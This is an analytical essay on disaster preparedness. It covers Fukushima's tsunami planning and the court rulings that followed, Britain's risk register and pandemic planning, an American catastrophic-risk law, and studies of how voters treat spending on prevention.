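The earthquake struck at 2:46 p.m. with a magnitude of 9.0, the largest in Japan's recorded history. It cut the station's outside power supply, and the running reactors shut down automatically. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, and without outside power the pumps that cooled it depended on emergency generators and batteries. Most of this equipment, along with the panels that distributed its power, was on the ground floors or in the basements. The tsunami flooded it, the fuel in reactors 1 to 3 overheated, and hydrogen explosions damaged the buildings. In May 2026 more than 22,600 people were still living as evacuees, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

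| | Height above sea level | Depth of water near the main buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Design tsunami, 1966 | 3.1 m | None |
| Design tsunami, 2002 | 5.4–5.7 m | None |
| Ground under reactors 1–4 | 10 m | – |
| TEPCO's 2008 calculation | Up to 15.7 m | Up to 2.6 m |
| Tsunami of 11 March 2011 | About 15.5 m | Up to 5.5 m |

The tsunami height modelled in 2008 was close to the height reached in 2011, but the flooding was different. In the model, the sea came over the south-eastern edge of the site but stayed below ground level along the eastern front. In 2011 it came over both the south-eastern edge and the eastern front, in far greater volume, after an earthquake with more than twenty times the energy of the modelled one.

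The Jogan deposits were the better guide to the size of the danger. Later modelling suggests that the Jogan earthquake of 869 was close to magnitude 9, only slightly smaller than the 2011 earthquake. TEPCO's chronology shows that it received a draft paper on Jogan in 2008 and ran a preliminary calculation that year. A spokesman later said that the paper's author had wanted more surveys before anyone applied the results to Fukushima.

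### Onagawa and Fudai

The nuclear plant nearest to the epicentre, at Onagawa, north-east of Sendai, survived. It belongs to a different company, Tohoku Electric Power. Early studies had suggested waves of only about 3 metres, and some planners thought that ground 12 metres above the sea would be high enough. Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president of the company who sat on its planning committee, insisted on 14.8 metres. He came from the Sendai plain, where people still told stories of the Jogan tsunami. Hirai died in 1986. In 2011 the earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre and the sea rose about 13 metres, which left the plant less than a metre above the water.

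Fudai, a fishing village of about 3,000 people further north, had lost more than 400 inhabitants to the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933. Kotoku Wamura, who had seen the aftermath in 1933, became mayor in 1947 and stayed in office for forty years. He had a seawall built and then pressed for a floodgate 15.5 metres high across the river valley. Critics mocked its size and considered its cost of about 3.6 billion yen a waste. The gate opened in 1984. Some water from the 2011 tsunami came over the top but did not reach the houses. The village lost only one person, who had gone to check on a boat.

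No civil engineer at TEPCO had the standing of Hirai or Wamura, who both had personal reasons to believe that a very large wave could come. The prefecture and the national government paid for Wamura's floodgate. Hirai demanded a higher site before construction, when the extra expense could still be added to the budget. TEPCO had made the opposite choice in the 1960s, cutting a bluff more than 30 metres high down to 10 metres and building there. By 2008 it would have had to pay for a large addition to a working plant and admit that the plant was unsafe until the work was finished.

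People remember Onagawa and Fudai because their defences turned out to be just high enough, so these two successes do not prove that determined individuals are enough. Taro, another town on the same coast with a long memory of tsunamis, had built 10-metre walls that were famous throughout Japan. The sea came over them in 2011 and killed more than a hundred people.

### The dispute over blame

The chairman of NAIIC, the parliamentary inquiry, called the accident "profoundly manmade" and wrote in 2012 that it "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". The inquiry criticised both the regulator, NISA, and the company, TEPCO. NISA had asked for TEPCO's safety checks by 2009, but TEPCO submitted incomplete interim reports and left tsunamis for the final version, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

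The courts have mostly refused to hold individuals or the state responsible. Three former executives, including Muto, were acquitted of criminal charges in 2019. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict for the two still alive on 5 March 2025, according to *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*, an article by the anti-nuclear group CNIC. In a suit brought by TEPCO's shareholders, a Tokyo court in 2022 ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, about $90 billion. The Tokyo High Court overturned that order on 6 June 2025, holding that the long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that called for immediate measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The shareholders said they would appeal, and the Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled yet.

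In the most important ruling for public policy, the Supreme Court held in June 2022 that the state did not owe the evacuees damages. A lower court had found that the responsible minister could have foreseen the danger by the end of 2002 and should have acted by the end of 2006. The Supreme Court's majority did not decide whether the minister should have acted. It reasoned that an order from him would probably have led to a seawall designed for the 2008 estimate, strongest on the south-east side, and that the tsunami would probably have flooded the plant anyway.

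Before the accident, Japanese plants relied on keeping the whole site dry, and Justice Kanno, who agreed with the majority, found no expert who had seriously argued that a seawall was not enough. Justice Kusano went further and reasoned that if the predicted earthquake had come exactly as described, the shaking would have been mild, as in 1896, so the outside power supply would probably have survived and the reactors might well have escaped a meltdown. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, TEPCO said in its defence that the 2008 calculation was only a trial, which assumed severe conditions without a reasonable model of where the wave would start.

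Justice Miura dissented. He argued that the law already required protection against extremely rare disasters, and that the minister could have seen the need for an order by about July 2003. A seawall would take years, so TEPCO would have had to make the emergency power equipment rooms watertight in the meantime, which it could have finished long before 2011. He rejected the argument that nobody had thought such measures necessary, because the company and the regulator had never properly examined the danger and should not benefit from their own neglect.

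The record gives Miura some support. The magazine's timeline lists making buildings watertight among TEPCO's measures of 2002, so the idea was not new. TEPCO also acknowledges that a study group found that water standing one metre above the ground at a nuclear plant would enter the buildings and disable the generators, but adds that the group did not consider how likely such a flood was. It remains uncertain whether watertight rooms would have held against 5.5 metres of water.

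A court awarding damages must decide whether the missing measure would have prevented the harm, but someone planning a defence needs only a reasonable chance that it will work. If the loss is roughly 13.3 trillion yen and its annual probability is the sceptical manager's 1 in 5,300, the expected loss is about 2.5 billion yen a year. A measure with an even chance of preventing that loss is worth about 1.25 billion yen ($9 million) a year. Kusano's argument would lower that sum and the Jogan evidence would raise it, but neither makes it obvious that TEPCO should have spent nothing.

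Courts have followed the 2022 ruling in later cases. On 2 September 2026 a court in Osaka rejected the claims of 221 evacuees against the state, according to *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, a Xinhua report by 张 (2026). It ordered TEPCO to pay some of them about 90 million yen in total, out of the 2.9 billion sought. In October the Sendai High Court again ordered TEPCO to pay in another case, according to Caixin. These awards do not by themselves establish that the company was negligent, because Japanese law makes nuclear operators pay for the damage they cause whether or not they were at fault.

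### What a duty to act would have required

Japan had a body that issued warnings and a minister who could order repairs, but no rule connecting the warnings to repair orders. The 2006 guide came closest to such a rule because it told operators to consider extremely rare tsunamis. However, it did not specify which evidence they had to accept, and the deadline for the checks passed without consequence.

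A stronger rule would have specified which evidence operators had to act on. Once the Earthquake Research Committee described a danger with an annual probability above a fixed threshold, such as 1 in 10,000, each operator would have had to calculate the effect on its plants within a year and give the result to the regulator. TEPCO took more than five years to make the calculation and almost three more to give it to the regulator.

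The rule would also have needed to reverse the burden of proof. Muto treated the assessment as unproven until the Society of Civil Engineers endorsed it. Under a duty to act, he could have commissioned the same study, but TEPCO would have had to protect the plant against the higher wave until the study gave a reason not to. It would have had to install protections that are quick to build and do not depend on an exact wave height, such as watertight doors and spare generators on the hill behind the reactors, and shut the plant down if it missed the deadline. Japan adopted layered protection of this kind after the accident, when money for safety is usually easier to find. Legally binding Dutch flood-defence standards show that a country can impose such duties in advance.

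Many of these precautions would turn out to be unnecessary, since the committee estimated a 6% chance that a tsunami earthquake would strike a given stretch of the trench within thirty years. It therefore makes sense to require the cheap measures at once and the seawall only after further study. But the rule would have to keep the operator from treating the calculated wave as the worst case, because a plant prepared only for the flood in the 2008 model might still have lost power in 2011.

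A binding warning also gives companies more reason to try to change its wording. TEPCO asked for changes to the new assessment in 2011 even though the old one had not obliged it to do anything. Scientists would need to draft such documents without private requests from the industry, and the regulator would need enough expertise to repeat an operator's calculations. The second safeguard is still relevant, since two top executives of a Japanese nuclear operator resigned in September 2026 amid a scandal over tampering with earthquake data, according to Hindustan Times' *Two top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign* (2026).

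## Britain's risk register and the pandemic it planned for

Japan had no rule requiring anyone to act on a tsunami warning, whereas Britain had a standing system in which officials identified the country's main dangers, scored them and planned for each. For more than a decade they ranked pandemic influenza among the gravest. In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought it was one of the countries best prepared for a pandemic. In *Module 1*, the first report of the public inquiry into COVID-19, Hallett (2024) concluded that Britain had been ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency and had planned for the wrong disease.

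### How the register works

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It covers 89 risks, from a pandemic to a ship blocking the entrance to a port. Each risk is the responsibility of a government department, which consults experts, estimates how likely and how harmful the event would be, and defends its estimates to outside reviewers.

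The department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for every risk, which is the worst plausible version of the event after excluding highly unlikely variations. A methods document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) explains that without a common rule, officials might compare the best case for one danger with the worst case for another. The scenario is a basis for planning, not a forecast. In the 2025 pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill and 2.5% of those people die, which is about 840,000 deaths.

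The department then gives the scenario two scores from 1 to 5. The likelihood score reflects the chance that the scenario happens at least once in the next five years, or two years for attacks, because hostile intentions can change quickly. The impact score combines seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, economic damage and the disruption of essential services.

The impact scale gives its top score of 5 to any event that causes more than 1,000 deaths, so it can't distinguish a disaster from a catastrophe. The upper limits for scores of 1 to 4 are 8, 40, 200 and 1,000 deaths. Each limit is five times the previous one, and if the scale continued in the same way, 840,000 deaths would score 9. Instead, a pandemic gets the same top impact score as a civil nuclear accident or a failure of the national electricity grid.

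### A century in five-year steps

A five-year period suits an emergency planner deciding what to rehearse next year, but it is much less suitable for deciding what to build or fund for generations. A century contains twenty such periods, and the table shows what each score implies over all twenty if the chance stays constant.

| Likelihood score | Chance in five years | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|
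| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 4% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 4–18% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 18–64% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 64–99.7% |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 99.7% |

A VEI 7 eruption somewhere in the world has a 0.5% to 1% chance of happening within five years, but a 10% to 18% chance within a century. The five-year figure would give it a likelihood score of 2, which looks negligible beside the scores for heatwaves and cyber attacks. The 2025 register mentions such an eruption only as a variation on its main volcanic scenario, an ash cloud that disrupts flights for a few weeks.

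Scoring dangers one at a time makes this worse. Suppose a country faces twenty unrelated catastrophes, each with a 0.5% chance of happening in five years. Each scores 2 for likelihood, but the chance that at least one happens is nearly 10% in five years and 87% in a century.

In 2014 and 2016, according to Hallett, officials excluded a risk only if its chance of occurring over five years was below 1 in 20,000. Even a super-eruption, at about 1 in 3,400 on the central estimate, would have been likely enough to include, so the exclusion rule was not the problem.

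The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts the chance of a pandemic within five years at 5–25%, which is too high to be falsely reassuring. If that is the chance of 840,000 deaths, the expected loss is between 8,400 and 42,000 deaths a year. This estimate is on the high side because the scenario assumes that no government action slows the disease. Still, a finance ministry could weigh it against the price of a stockpile or a laboratory, which it could not do with a pair of scores on a grid.

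### Two diseases and the gap between them

Before COVID-19, the only two scenarios for human disease in the classified assessment were pandemic influenza and a new infectious disease on the scale of SARS. SARS, a coronavirus, killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003, none of them in Britain.

| Year of assessment | Deaths in Britain, pandemic influenza | Deaths in Britain, new infectious disease |
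|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

COVID-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in Britain by June 2023, according to official figures. It was a new coronavirus, like the disease in the right-hand column, but its death toll was much closer to the one in the left-hand column, a combination that no scenario described.

Planners also made opposite assumptions about what the state could do in the two scenarios. They expected officials to keep the small outbreak small by tracing and isolating each patient's contacts. They assumed the influenza pandemic would run its course unchecked, and prepared to treat the sick and cope with the dead. This was defensible for influenza, which usually spreads too fast for contact tracers to keep up, but it left nobody responsible for working out what it would take to trace contacts on a national scale.

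Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, called this a failure of "doctrine". His predecessor Jeremy Hunt agreed. Christopher Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, said he "half" agreed, because a country also needs a plan for when containment fails. That is a fair reservation, but Britain had planned only for when containment fails. Its sole pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt only with influenza. Hallett found that it paid too little attention to prevention and to the economic and social cost of the response, and that the government virtually abandoned it when the pandemic began.

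Britain's risk planning had drawn criticism before Covid-19. Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009, recorded unease in 2010 that readers might mistake a worst-case scenario for a prediction. In October 2013 Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister that officials used the risk assessment fairly well to plan for emergencies and their aftermath, but unevenly to prevent them. He raised the point with the Cabinet Office twice more in 2014, and told the Covid-19 inquiry he had begun to sound like "a broken record". In 2017 a board overseeing the next assessment thought supporting decisions about prevention was admirable, provided it did not make the document less agile.

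From 2008 to 2019, successive assessments stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS, but that plan may never have existed. Hallett asked for it and received only two interim plans, which public health agencies had written in 2003 and 2014. The second was for internal use. Anyone reading the assessments would reasonably have thought that the risk was being dealt with.

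### Exercise Cygnus and the years after it

In October 2016 the government spent three days rehearsing a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The final report found preparations "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic", according to Peters, a reporter for the local-government magazine The MJ. Officials therefore knew more than three years before COVID-19 that Britain's plans were inadequate even for the disease it had planned for.

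The report listed 22 detailed lessons. Local councils would have had to carry out much of any response, but the inquiry heard that Whitehall kept the lessons from them. In 2018 and 2019 officials put much of the pandemic work on hold while they prepared for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union. The government published the report only in the autumn of 2020, after the first wave.

The devolved governments also maintained their planning poorly. Scotland's cabinet sub-committee on resilience had not met since 2010. Northern Ireland did not update its risk assessment between 2013 and the pandemic. Its health department warned in its 2018/2019 risk register that "inadequate planning and preparedness" might leave the health service unable to respond. The department then did too little about this because, the inquiry was told, it lacked resources. In Wales, the scores on the government's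 register implied that the country had become better at limiting the effects of a pandemic. The Welsh government's former top official accepted that the entries were too general and had probably given false assurance.

These lapses differ from the missing scenario. A better list of diseases would not have helped a committee that never met, and better upkeep of the 2011 strategy would not have produced a mass testing system, because the strategy did not include one. Britain needed to fix both problems. Hallett treats them as parts of one failure, along with a crowded and confusing set of institutions and with advisers who were too slow to disagree with one another.

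### Could anyone have foreseen it?

Hallett rejects some government departments' claim to the inquiry that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could reasonably have expected it. A coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable, even if its date was not, after SARS and the 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in South Korean hospitals. The committee whose advice was used for the small scenario had warned in 2013 that nobody could yet estimate how likely or how harmful a new disease would be. The health department still settled on a figure of 200 deaths.

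Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat responsible for the assessment from 2016 to 2020, offered a better defence. She argued that no government can plan for everything, so it should build general capabilities and adapt them quickly, and that her staff did not have the capacity to work through several scenarios for each disease. Her argument is sound, but the general capability most relevant to a new respiratory disease, testing and tracing that could grow quickly, was missing, and one more scenario would probably have exposed that. Planners needed to ask what they would do about a disease that was slower than influenza and much more widespread than SARS, which did not require predicting a coronavirus.

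Hallett also wants planners to give less weight to likelihood, as the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended in 2021. That seems right for deciding which scenarios to examine, because the estimates are rough and examining an unlikely event can reveal a missing capability. It is harder to accept for deciding how much to spend, because a government that ignored probability would have no reason to prefer a defence against pandemics to an equally expensive one against something a thousand times rarer. The wide disagreements in the forecasting tournaments are a reason to use a range of probabilities rather than ignore probability altogether.

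The official assessments also considered each emergency separately from the response to it. In July 2019 Patrick Vallance, Walport's successor, wrote to Hammond that their method did not capture well enough how one risk can set off another. No scenario included a lockdown, so nobody had assessed the side effects of one in advance. Between February and April 2020 Britain's national income fell by 25%, partly because of the lockdown.

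### What changed afterwards

The government replied to the inquiry in January 2025 and published a new edition of the register the same month. It published another edition, with 95 entries, in July 2026. The table compares some of Hallett's ten recommendations with the position that month.

| Recommendation | Position by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| A cabinet-level committee on preparedness, chaired by the government's leader or deputy leader | The prime minister set up a committee; its chair in January 2025 was another senior minister |
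| An end to the system in which one department leads on each whole-country emergency | The government still uses it |
| A range of scenarios in place of a single worst case | One main scenario for each risk, with variations; changes to the method from 2027 |
| A UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years | Exercise Pegasus, in 2025 |
| A public report within three months of each exercise | Due in winter 2026 |
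| Regular challenge by outside "red teams" | A new unit challenged the 2026 review of capabilities; officials piloted independent panels in December 2025 |

The disagreement over the second recommendation is one of principle. In *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a report on its first year of reforms, the Cabinet Office argues that a lead department has the relevant expertise and contacts and gives a clear line of accountability. This is persuasive for an outbreak of animal disease, but a pandemic also closes schools and strains public finances, and a health department has no special knowledge of education or finance. The Cabinet Office has strengthened its own role in such emergencies but left departments in the lead.

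Exercise Pegasus was the largest pandemic rehearsal in British history. Its first findings informed a new pandemic strategy in March 2026, which sets out improvements up to 2030. The government used these findings much faster than it used the results of Cygnus. But the full report will appear at least eleven months after the exercise, and without it, outsiders cannot check whether the strategy addresses the problems the exercise exposed.

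The disease scenarios have improved more than the method. The 2025 register includes a new coronavirus among its pandemic variations, and its list of necessary capabilities begins with surveillance, isolation and contact tracing that can be scaled up. It also states that failure to contain a small outbreak could lead to a pandemic, a link missing from the old pair of scenarios. Yet the two main scenarios are still far apart, with up to 500 deaths in one and up to 840,000 in the other.

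The register covers only "acute" risks, which call for an emergency response. In July 2025 the government published a separate Chronic Risks Analysis for long-term risks such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, which do their damage gradually and make emergencies worse. It gives no probabilities for these risks, and officials are meant to think through possible futures instead. The division is sensible, but a danger can be both chronic and acute. In reply to a parliamentary question in February 2026 about the possibility of losing control of an AI system, the minister responsible, Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to AI's place among the chronic risks, although such an event could also be sudden.

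Britain's planning for solar storms suggests that it has not fully applied the lessons of the pandemic to other rare dangers. The register includes a storm about as strong as the one in 1859. The National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (March 2026) found that the centre of government did not fully know how each sector would respond to such a storm, and that officials had done little to test the plans. They would presumably be even less ready for a storm on the scale of the Miyake events.

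The government has repeatedly reorganised the unit in charge. In September 2022 it split its emergency secretariat into one team for long-term resilience and another for crises, with little change in staff numbers. In 2025 it merged the two teams again.

### A thirty-year view in American law

The United States has tried assessing risks over a longer period. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill, required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to assess threats that could set back or end civilisation worldwide. They had to report to Congress within a year, and every ten years after that, with expert estimates of the risk over the next thirty years. The law also required a strategy for keeping civilians alive and well through a catastrophe, and an exercise to test it.

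The work went to RAND, which published its assessment in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. It covered six hazards: asteroid and comet impacts, very large volcanic eruptions, severe pandemics, nuclear war, abrupt and severe climate change, and AI. RAND concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably rise further in the coming decade.

A VEI 7 eruption has a 3% to 6% chance of occurring over thirty years, compared with at most 1% over the five years the British register covers, so the American approach makes the danger harder to dismiss. It also treats the eruption as a hazard in its own right rather than as a cause of flight delays. The British register is better maintained, since departments now revise it continually and local responders use it in their plans. Because the American report appears only every ten years, it could easily reach a Congress in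 which few members remember requesting the first one. A country could keep both a short list for emergency responders and a long one for the people who decide what to build.

### The Pandemic Agreement

COVID-19 also led governments to promise one another that they would prepare better. In December 2021 they decided to negotiate a treaty under the World Health Organization (WHO), whose assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The United States had left the talks in January 2025.

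The governments had put off negotiating the hardest part of the agreement, under which countries that discover a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return participating manufacturers would set aside a share of their vaccines, tests and drugs for the WHO to distribute. Poorer countries wanted firm guarantees of supply, while richer ones with large drug industries worried about the obligations on their companies. The assembly left the details to an annex, which governments were still negotiating more than five years after the first lockdowns. The treaty could not open for signature until they adopted the annex, and it would not bind anyone until sixty countries had ratified it.

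## How voters treat spending on disaster preparedness

British officials learned from Exercise Cygnus in 2016 that their pandemic plans were inadequate, but then put much of the remaining work on hold. Elected politicians would have more reason to finish such work if voters rewarded them for it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that voters in the United States reward the president's party for sending help after a disaster, but not for preparing before one.

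### Votes and disaster money, county by county

The study covers the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties. Every federal payment has a programme code, and Healy and Malhotra sorted the codes by purpose. They counted compensation for lost crops and grants for clearing debris as relief. Preparedness included flood-control works, grants to make buildings safer, and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes. They left out a programme of grants to firefighters that grew greatly after the attacks of September 2001, because most of that money related to terrorism.

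Between 1985 and 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion a year in damage to property and crops. The federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of nearly sixteen to one.

The researchers compared each county with itself at other elections and allowed for national swings, so a county's usual loyalties could not distort the result. If relief in the three years before an election rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the county's vote. Nationally, the researchers estimate that 1% more relief, or about $122 million over a four-year cycle, would win about 4,500 votes, or one for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. The estimate was slightly negative, and even the top of its 95% confidence interval was less than a fifth of the estimate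 for relief.

Short memories do not seem to be the reason, since spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect on votes as spending over three years. Large projects did not earn more votes than small ones. Voters rewarded relief spending only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for shared needs such as debris removal. Almost all preparedness money paid for shared protection (only 0.4% went to individuals), so the study cannot show whether voters object to paying in advance or reward only money given directly to individuals.

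Gasper and Reeves (2011) also support the finding on relief. They studied elections for governor and president from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punish incumbents for severe weather damage, but respond far more strongly to what officials do about it. This need not be irrational. *Learning about voter rationality* (2023) argues that voters can learn about the incumbent from a shock, which can change their votes even if they blame nobody for it. Voters can see how well a president organises help after a hurricane, but they learn very little from a levee that no flood has tested.

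### Where the figure of $15 comes from

Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of damage. They found that 1% more preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles was associated with about 0.105% less damage in the current one. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the reduction was worth $49.4 million. One percent of the spending was $6.7 million, which implies $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar within a single cycle.

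A levee lasts longer than one four-year cycle, but it wears out, and later benefits are worth less today. With interest at 4% a year and wear at 6%, the present value of the benefit falls by about a third from one cycle to the next. The first cycle's $7.37 has a present value of about $5.00, the second cycle adds $3.39 and the third $2.30. If the series continues indefinitely, the total is roughly $15.

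The standard error that Healy and Malhotra report implies a wide 95% confidence interval, from about $3 to $27 for each dollar spent, and this doesn't include uncertainty about interest or wear. Even $3 would be a good return. But the estimate is an average, and they acknowledge that the next dollar would probably achieve less, because governments tend to pay for the most urgent projects first.

Counties also did not receive the money at random. Some got it after a disaster, and a bad few years are usually followed by quieter ones, which makes any spending in between look effective. Controlling for past damage and relief reduced the estimated effect by about a fifth, and differences the researchers could not measure may have inflated the remaining estimate. On the other hand, the figure leaves out any lives saved.

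The $15 estimate describes defences against common storms and floods, because in 95% of cases a county had suffered at least one damaging event in the three years before an election, so it is a poor guide to very rare catastrophes. Voters do not reward these defences even though they may see them work within a few years, so they seem even less likely to reward preparations for a VEI 7 eruption.

### Why well-informed voters might punish prevention

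Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic because they "seem interested only in the cure". *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty 2019) offers a different explanation, using a formal model in which voters are fully rational and know that incumbents spend too little on prevention. Because these voters cannot see politicians' motives, they still re-elect incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

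An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 towns each have a mayor, and 90 of the mayors are honest. A levee costs $10 million. Honest mayors propose one only where the river is dangerous, which is in a fifth of their towns, and each of their levees prevents $15 million of damage. The 10 dishonest mayors always propose one because they can steal from the contracts, and each of their levees prevents only $5 million of damage. Voters can see the proposal but not the danger or the theft.

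| | Honest | Dishonest | Chance of being honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors who propose a levee | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| Mayors who do not | 72 | 0 | 100% |
| Typical challengers | 90 in 100 | 10 in 100 | 90% |

The 28 levees would cost $280 million and prevent $320 million of damage, so voters would gain from them overall. But a mayor who proposes one has only a 64% chance of being honest, compared with 90% for a challenger. Voters who care about who runs the town next should therefore replace that mayor.

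Honest mayors can predict that voters will suspect them of theft if they propose a levee. If they think they can do more good by staying in office than by building one levee, they stop proposing levees, even where the river is dangerous. Dishonest mayors also stop if they value their jobs more than what they could steal. All the mayors then win re-election, and voters would still suspect any mayor who proposed a levee. No town builds one, even though voters know that some towns need it.

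These voters already know that levees pay for themselves, so telling them would change nothing. They need evidence about whether the mayor is honest. Suppose an auditor examines every proposal before the election and never accuses an honest mayor. If the audit exposes eight of the ten dishonest mayors, 18 honest and two dishonest ones pass it. A mayor who passes then has a 90% chance of being honest, the same as a challenger. If the auditor catches fewer than eight, voters still have reason to replace a mayor who passes, so a weak audit may not lead to any more levees being built.

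Doubts about competence can have a similar effect. *To Act or not to Act?* (2020) models an incumbent who has private information about a threat. A competent incumbent uses that information if voters judge her only by results, but ignores it if they also consider what her choice reveals about her competence. More sophisticated voters can therefore end up with worse decisions.

Talbot Andrews and colleagues studied suspicion of leaders in a laboratory experiment, described in UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* Thirty students played in groups of five for real money. Some were leaders who knew the cost of preventing a simulated disaster and could exaggerate it to the others. When leaders profited from exaggeration, the others trusted them less and contributed less. The sample was small, but the result shows that people can hold back money for prevention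 even when they know its value.

### Does living through a disaster change people's minds?

The mayor of Fudai had seen the aftermath of a tsunami before he built his floodgate. For *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) surveyed 2,618 Americans to test whether surviving a disaster makes people want more preparation. They asked respondents to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, and to rate a proposed dam that would reduce the damage from a local flood by $20 million.

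People who reported being strongly affected by disasters in the past ten years gave preparedness only $0.6 million more than those least affected, a difference well within the margin of error. County records of injuries and economic damage did not predict people's answers either. However, the measure of personal experience included road closures and school shutdowns, so the result is weak evidence about the few people who had lost a home or a relative.

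Patience predicted support for preparedness better than experience did. The most patient third of respondents allocated about $2 million more to preparedness than the least patient third, and rated their support for the dam more than six points higher on a 100-point scale. Information also raised allocations. Some respondents read that earlier investment could have reduced the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, from $100 billion to $7 billion. They allocated about $5 million more to preparedness than those who had not read this, whose average was $44 million. Lack of information is therefore part of the problem, but even reading about a saving this large raised allocations only modestly.

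The dam's price had little effect on support, which was under five points higher at $2 million than at $14 million. Respondents read that the river flooded once every ten years, so the dam would save about $2 million a year on average. Even the $14 million dam would pay for itself in about seven years if future savings were not discounted.

Evidence from Japan is also discouraging. Bechtel and Mannino cite a study by Plümper and colleagues, which found that municipalities with more past exposure to tsunamis suffered more damage in the 2011 tsunami. People may have failed to learn from earlier tsunamis, or tsunamis may repeatedly hit the same places hardest.

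### How spending rises and falls after a catastrophe

Governments spend heavily on prevention after the most famous disasters. The United States spent $16 billion on counterterrorism at home and abroad in 2001, and $260 billion in 2008, when it took up 8.7% of the federal budget. Domestic spending peaked at $74 billion in 2009. Some scholars call this rise and the decline that follows it the "prevention cycle", but domestic counterterrorism had fallen only to 1.8% of the federal budget by 2017, from a peak of 2.2%, so most of the increase remained after sixteen years.

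Hurricane Katrina produced a much shorter cycle. Federal grants to reduce damage from future disasters reached a record in the year of the storm, fell, and rose again around the severe hurricane seasons of 2016 and 2017. Public interest also seems to have faded. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern, according to Healy and Malhotra, though part of the drop is due to the later question allowing one answer instead of two.

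After the Fukushima accident, Japan's main sacrifice for prevention was electricity, and by May 2012 none of its nuclear plants was running. Higher electricity prices led Japanese households to use less heating, and Neidell and colleagues estimate that as many as 4,500 more people may have died of cold. World output of nuclear power fell by more than 10% between 2010 and 2012, then recovered within eight years. This recovery is weak evidence that people stopped worrying, since output would also recover if other countries built reactors while Japan's stayed shut.

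No single cause fits all three cases well. Fading fear would explain why governments act quickly and then lose interest, but Americans' fear of terrorism peaked just after the attacks, seven years before spending did. Wars and new security agencies presumably take years to build up and are hard to shrink. Spending more for a while after an attack can also be reasonable, because one attack may mean others are coming. That reasoning doesn't apply to hurricanes, since one bad season is little evidence about the next.

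The flood grants have a more practical explanation. Strengthening a building is cheaper during repairs than afterward, and in the United States a presidential disaster declaration releases money for some kinds of prevention. Politicians' wish to be seen acting fits all three cases, but we can't tell from three famous disasters how much it contributed. Most disasters do not start a cycle. In Healy and Malhotra's county data, damage led to more relief spending but not to significantly more preparedness spending.

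When spending does rise, public interest can fade before the work is finished. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began to improve the city's levees and planned to finish by 1978. It later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was still incomplete when Hurricane Katrina struck.

### Evidence that voters want prevention

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that the public cares about preventing disasters. They report a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans in which 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would do the opposite. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also favored prevention. A second survey in 2023, when COVID-19 was less prominent, gave similar results.

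They also asked people whether they would re-elect an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. The electoral gain from spending more on prevention was 3.3 times the gain from spending more on relief. This is evidence against both Gailmard and Patty's explanation and Healy and Malhotra's, because respondents rewarded the spending even though they knew nothing about the governor's motives. But people may be slower to suspect an imaginary governor than a real one who awards real contracts.

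Survey answers don't commit anyone to spending, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at votes. They found eleven proposals on disaster preparedness that state legislatures put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of them, or 82%, compared with 75% of state legislatures' proposals on all subjects. Eleven votes are too few to show that prevention is especially popular, but they suggest that voters are not hostile to it.

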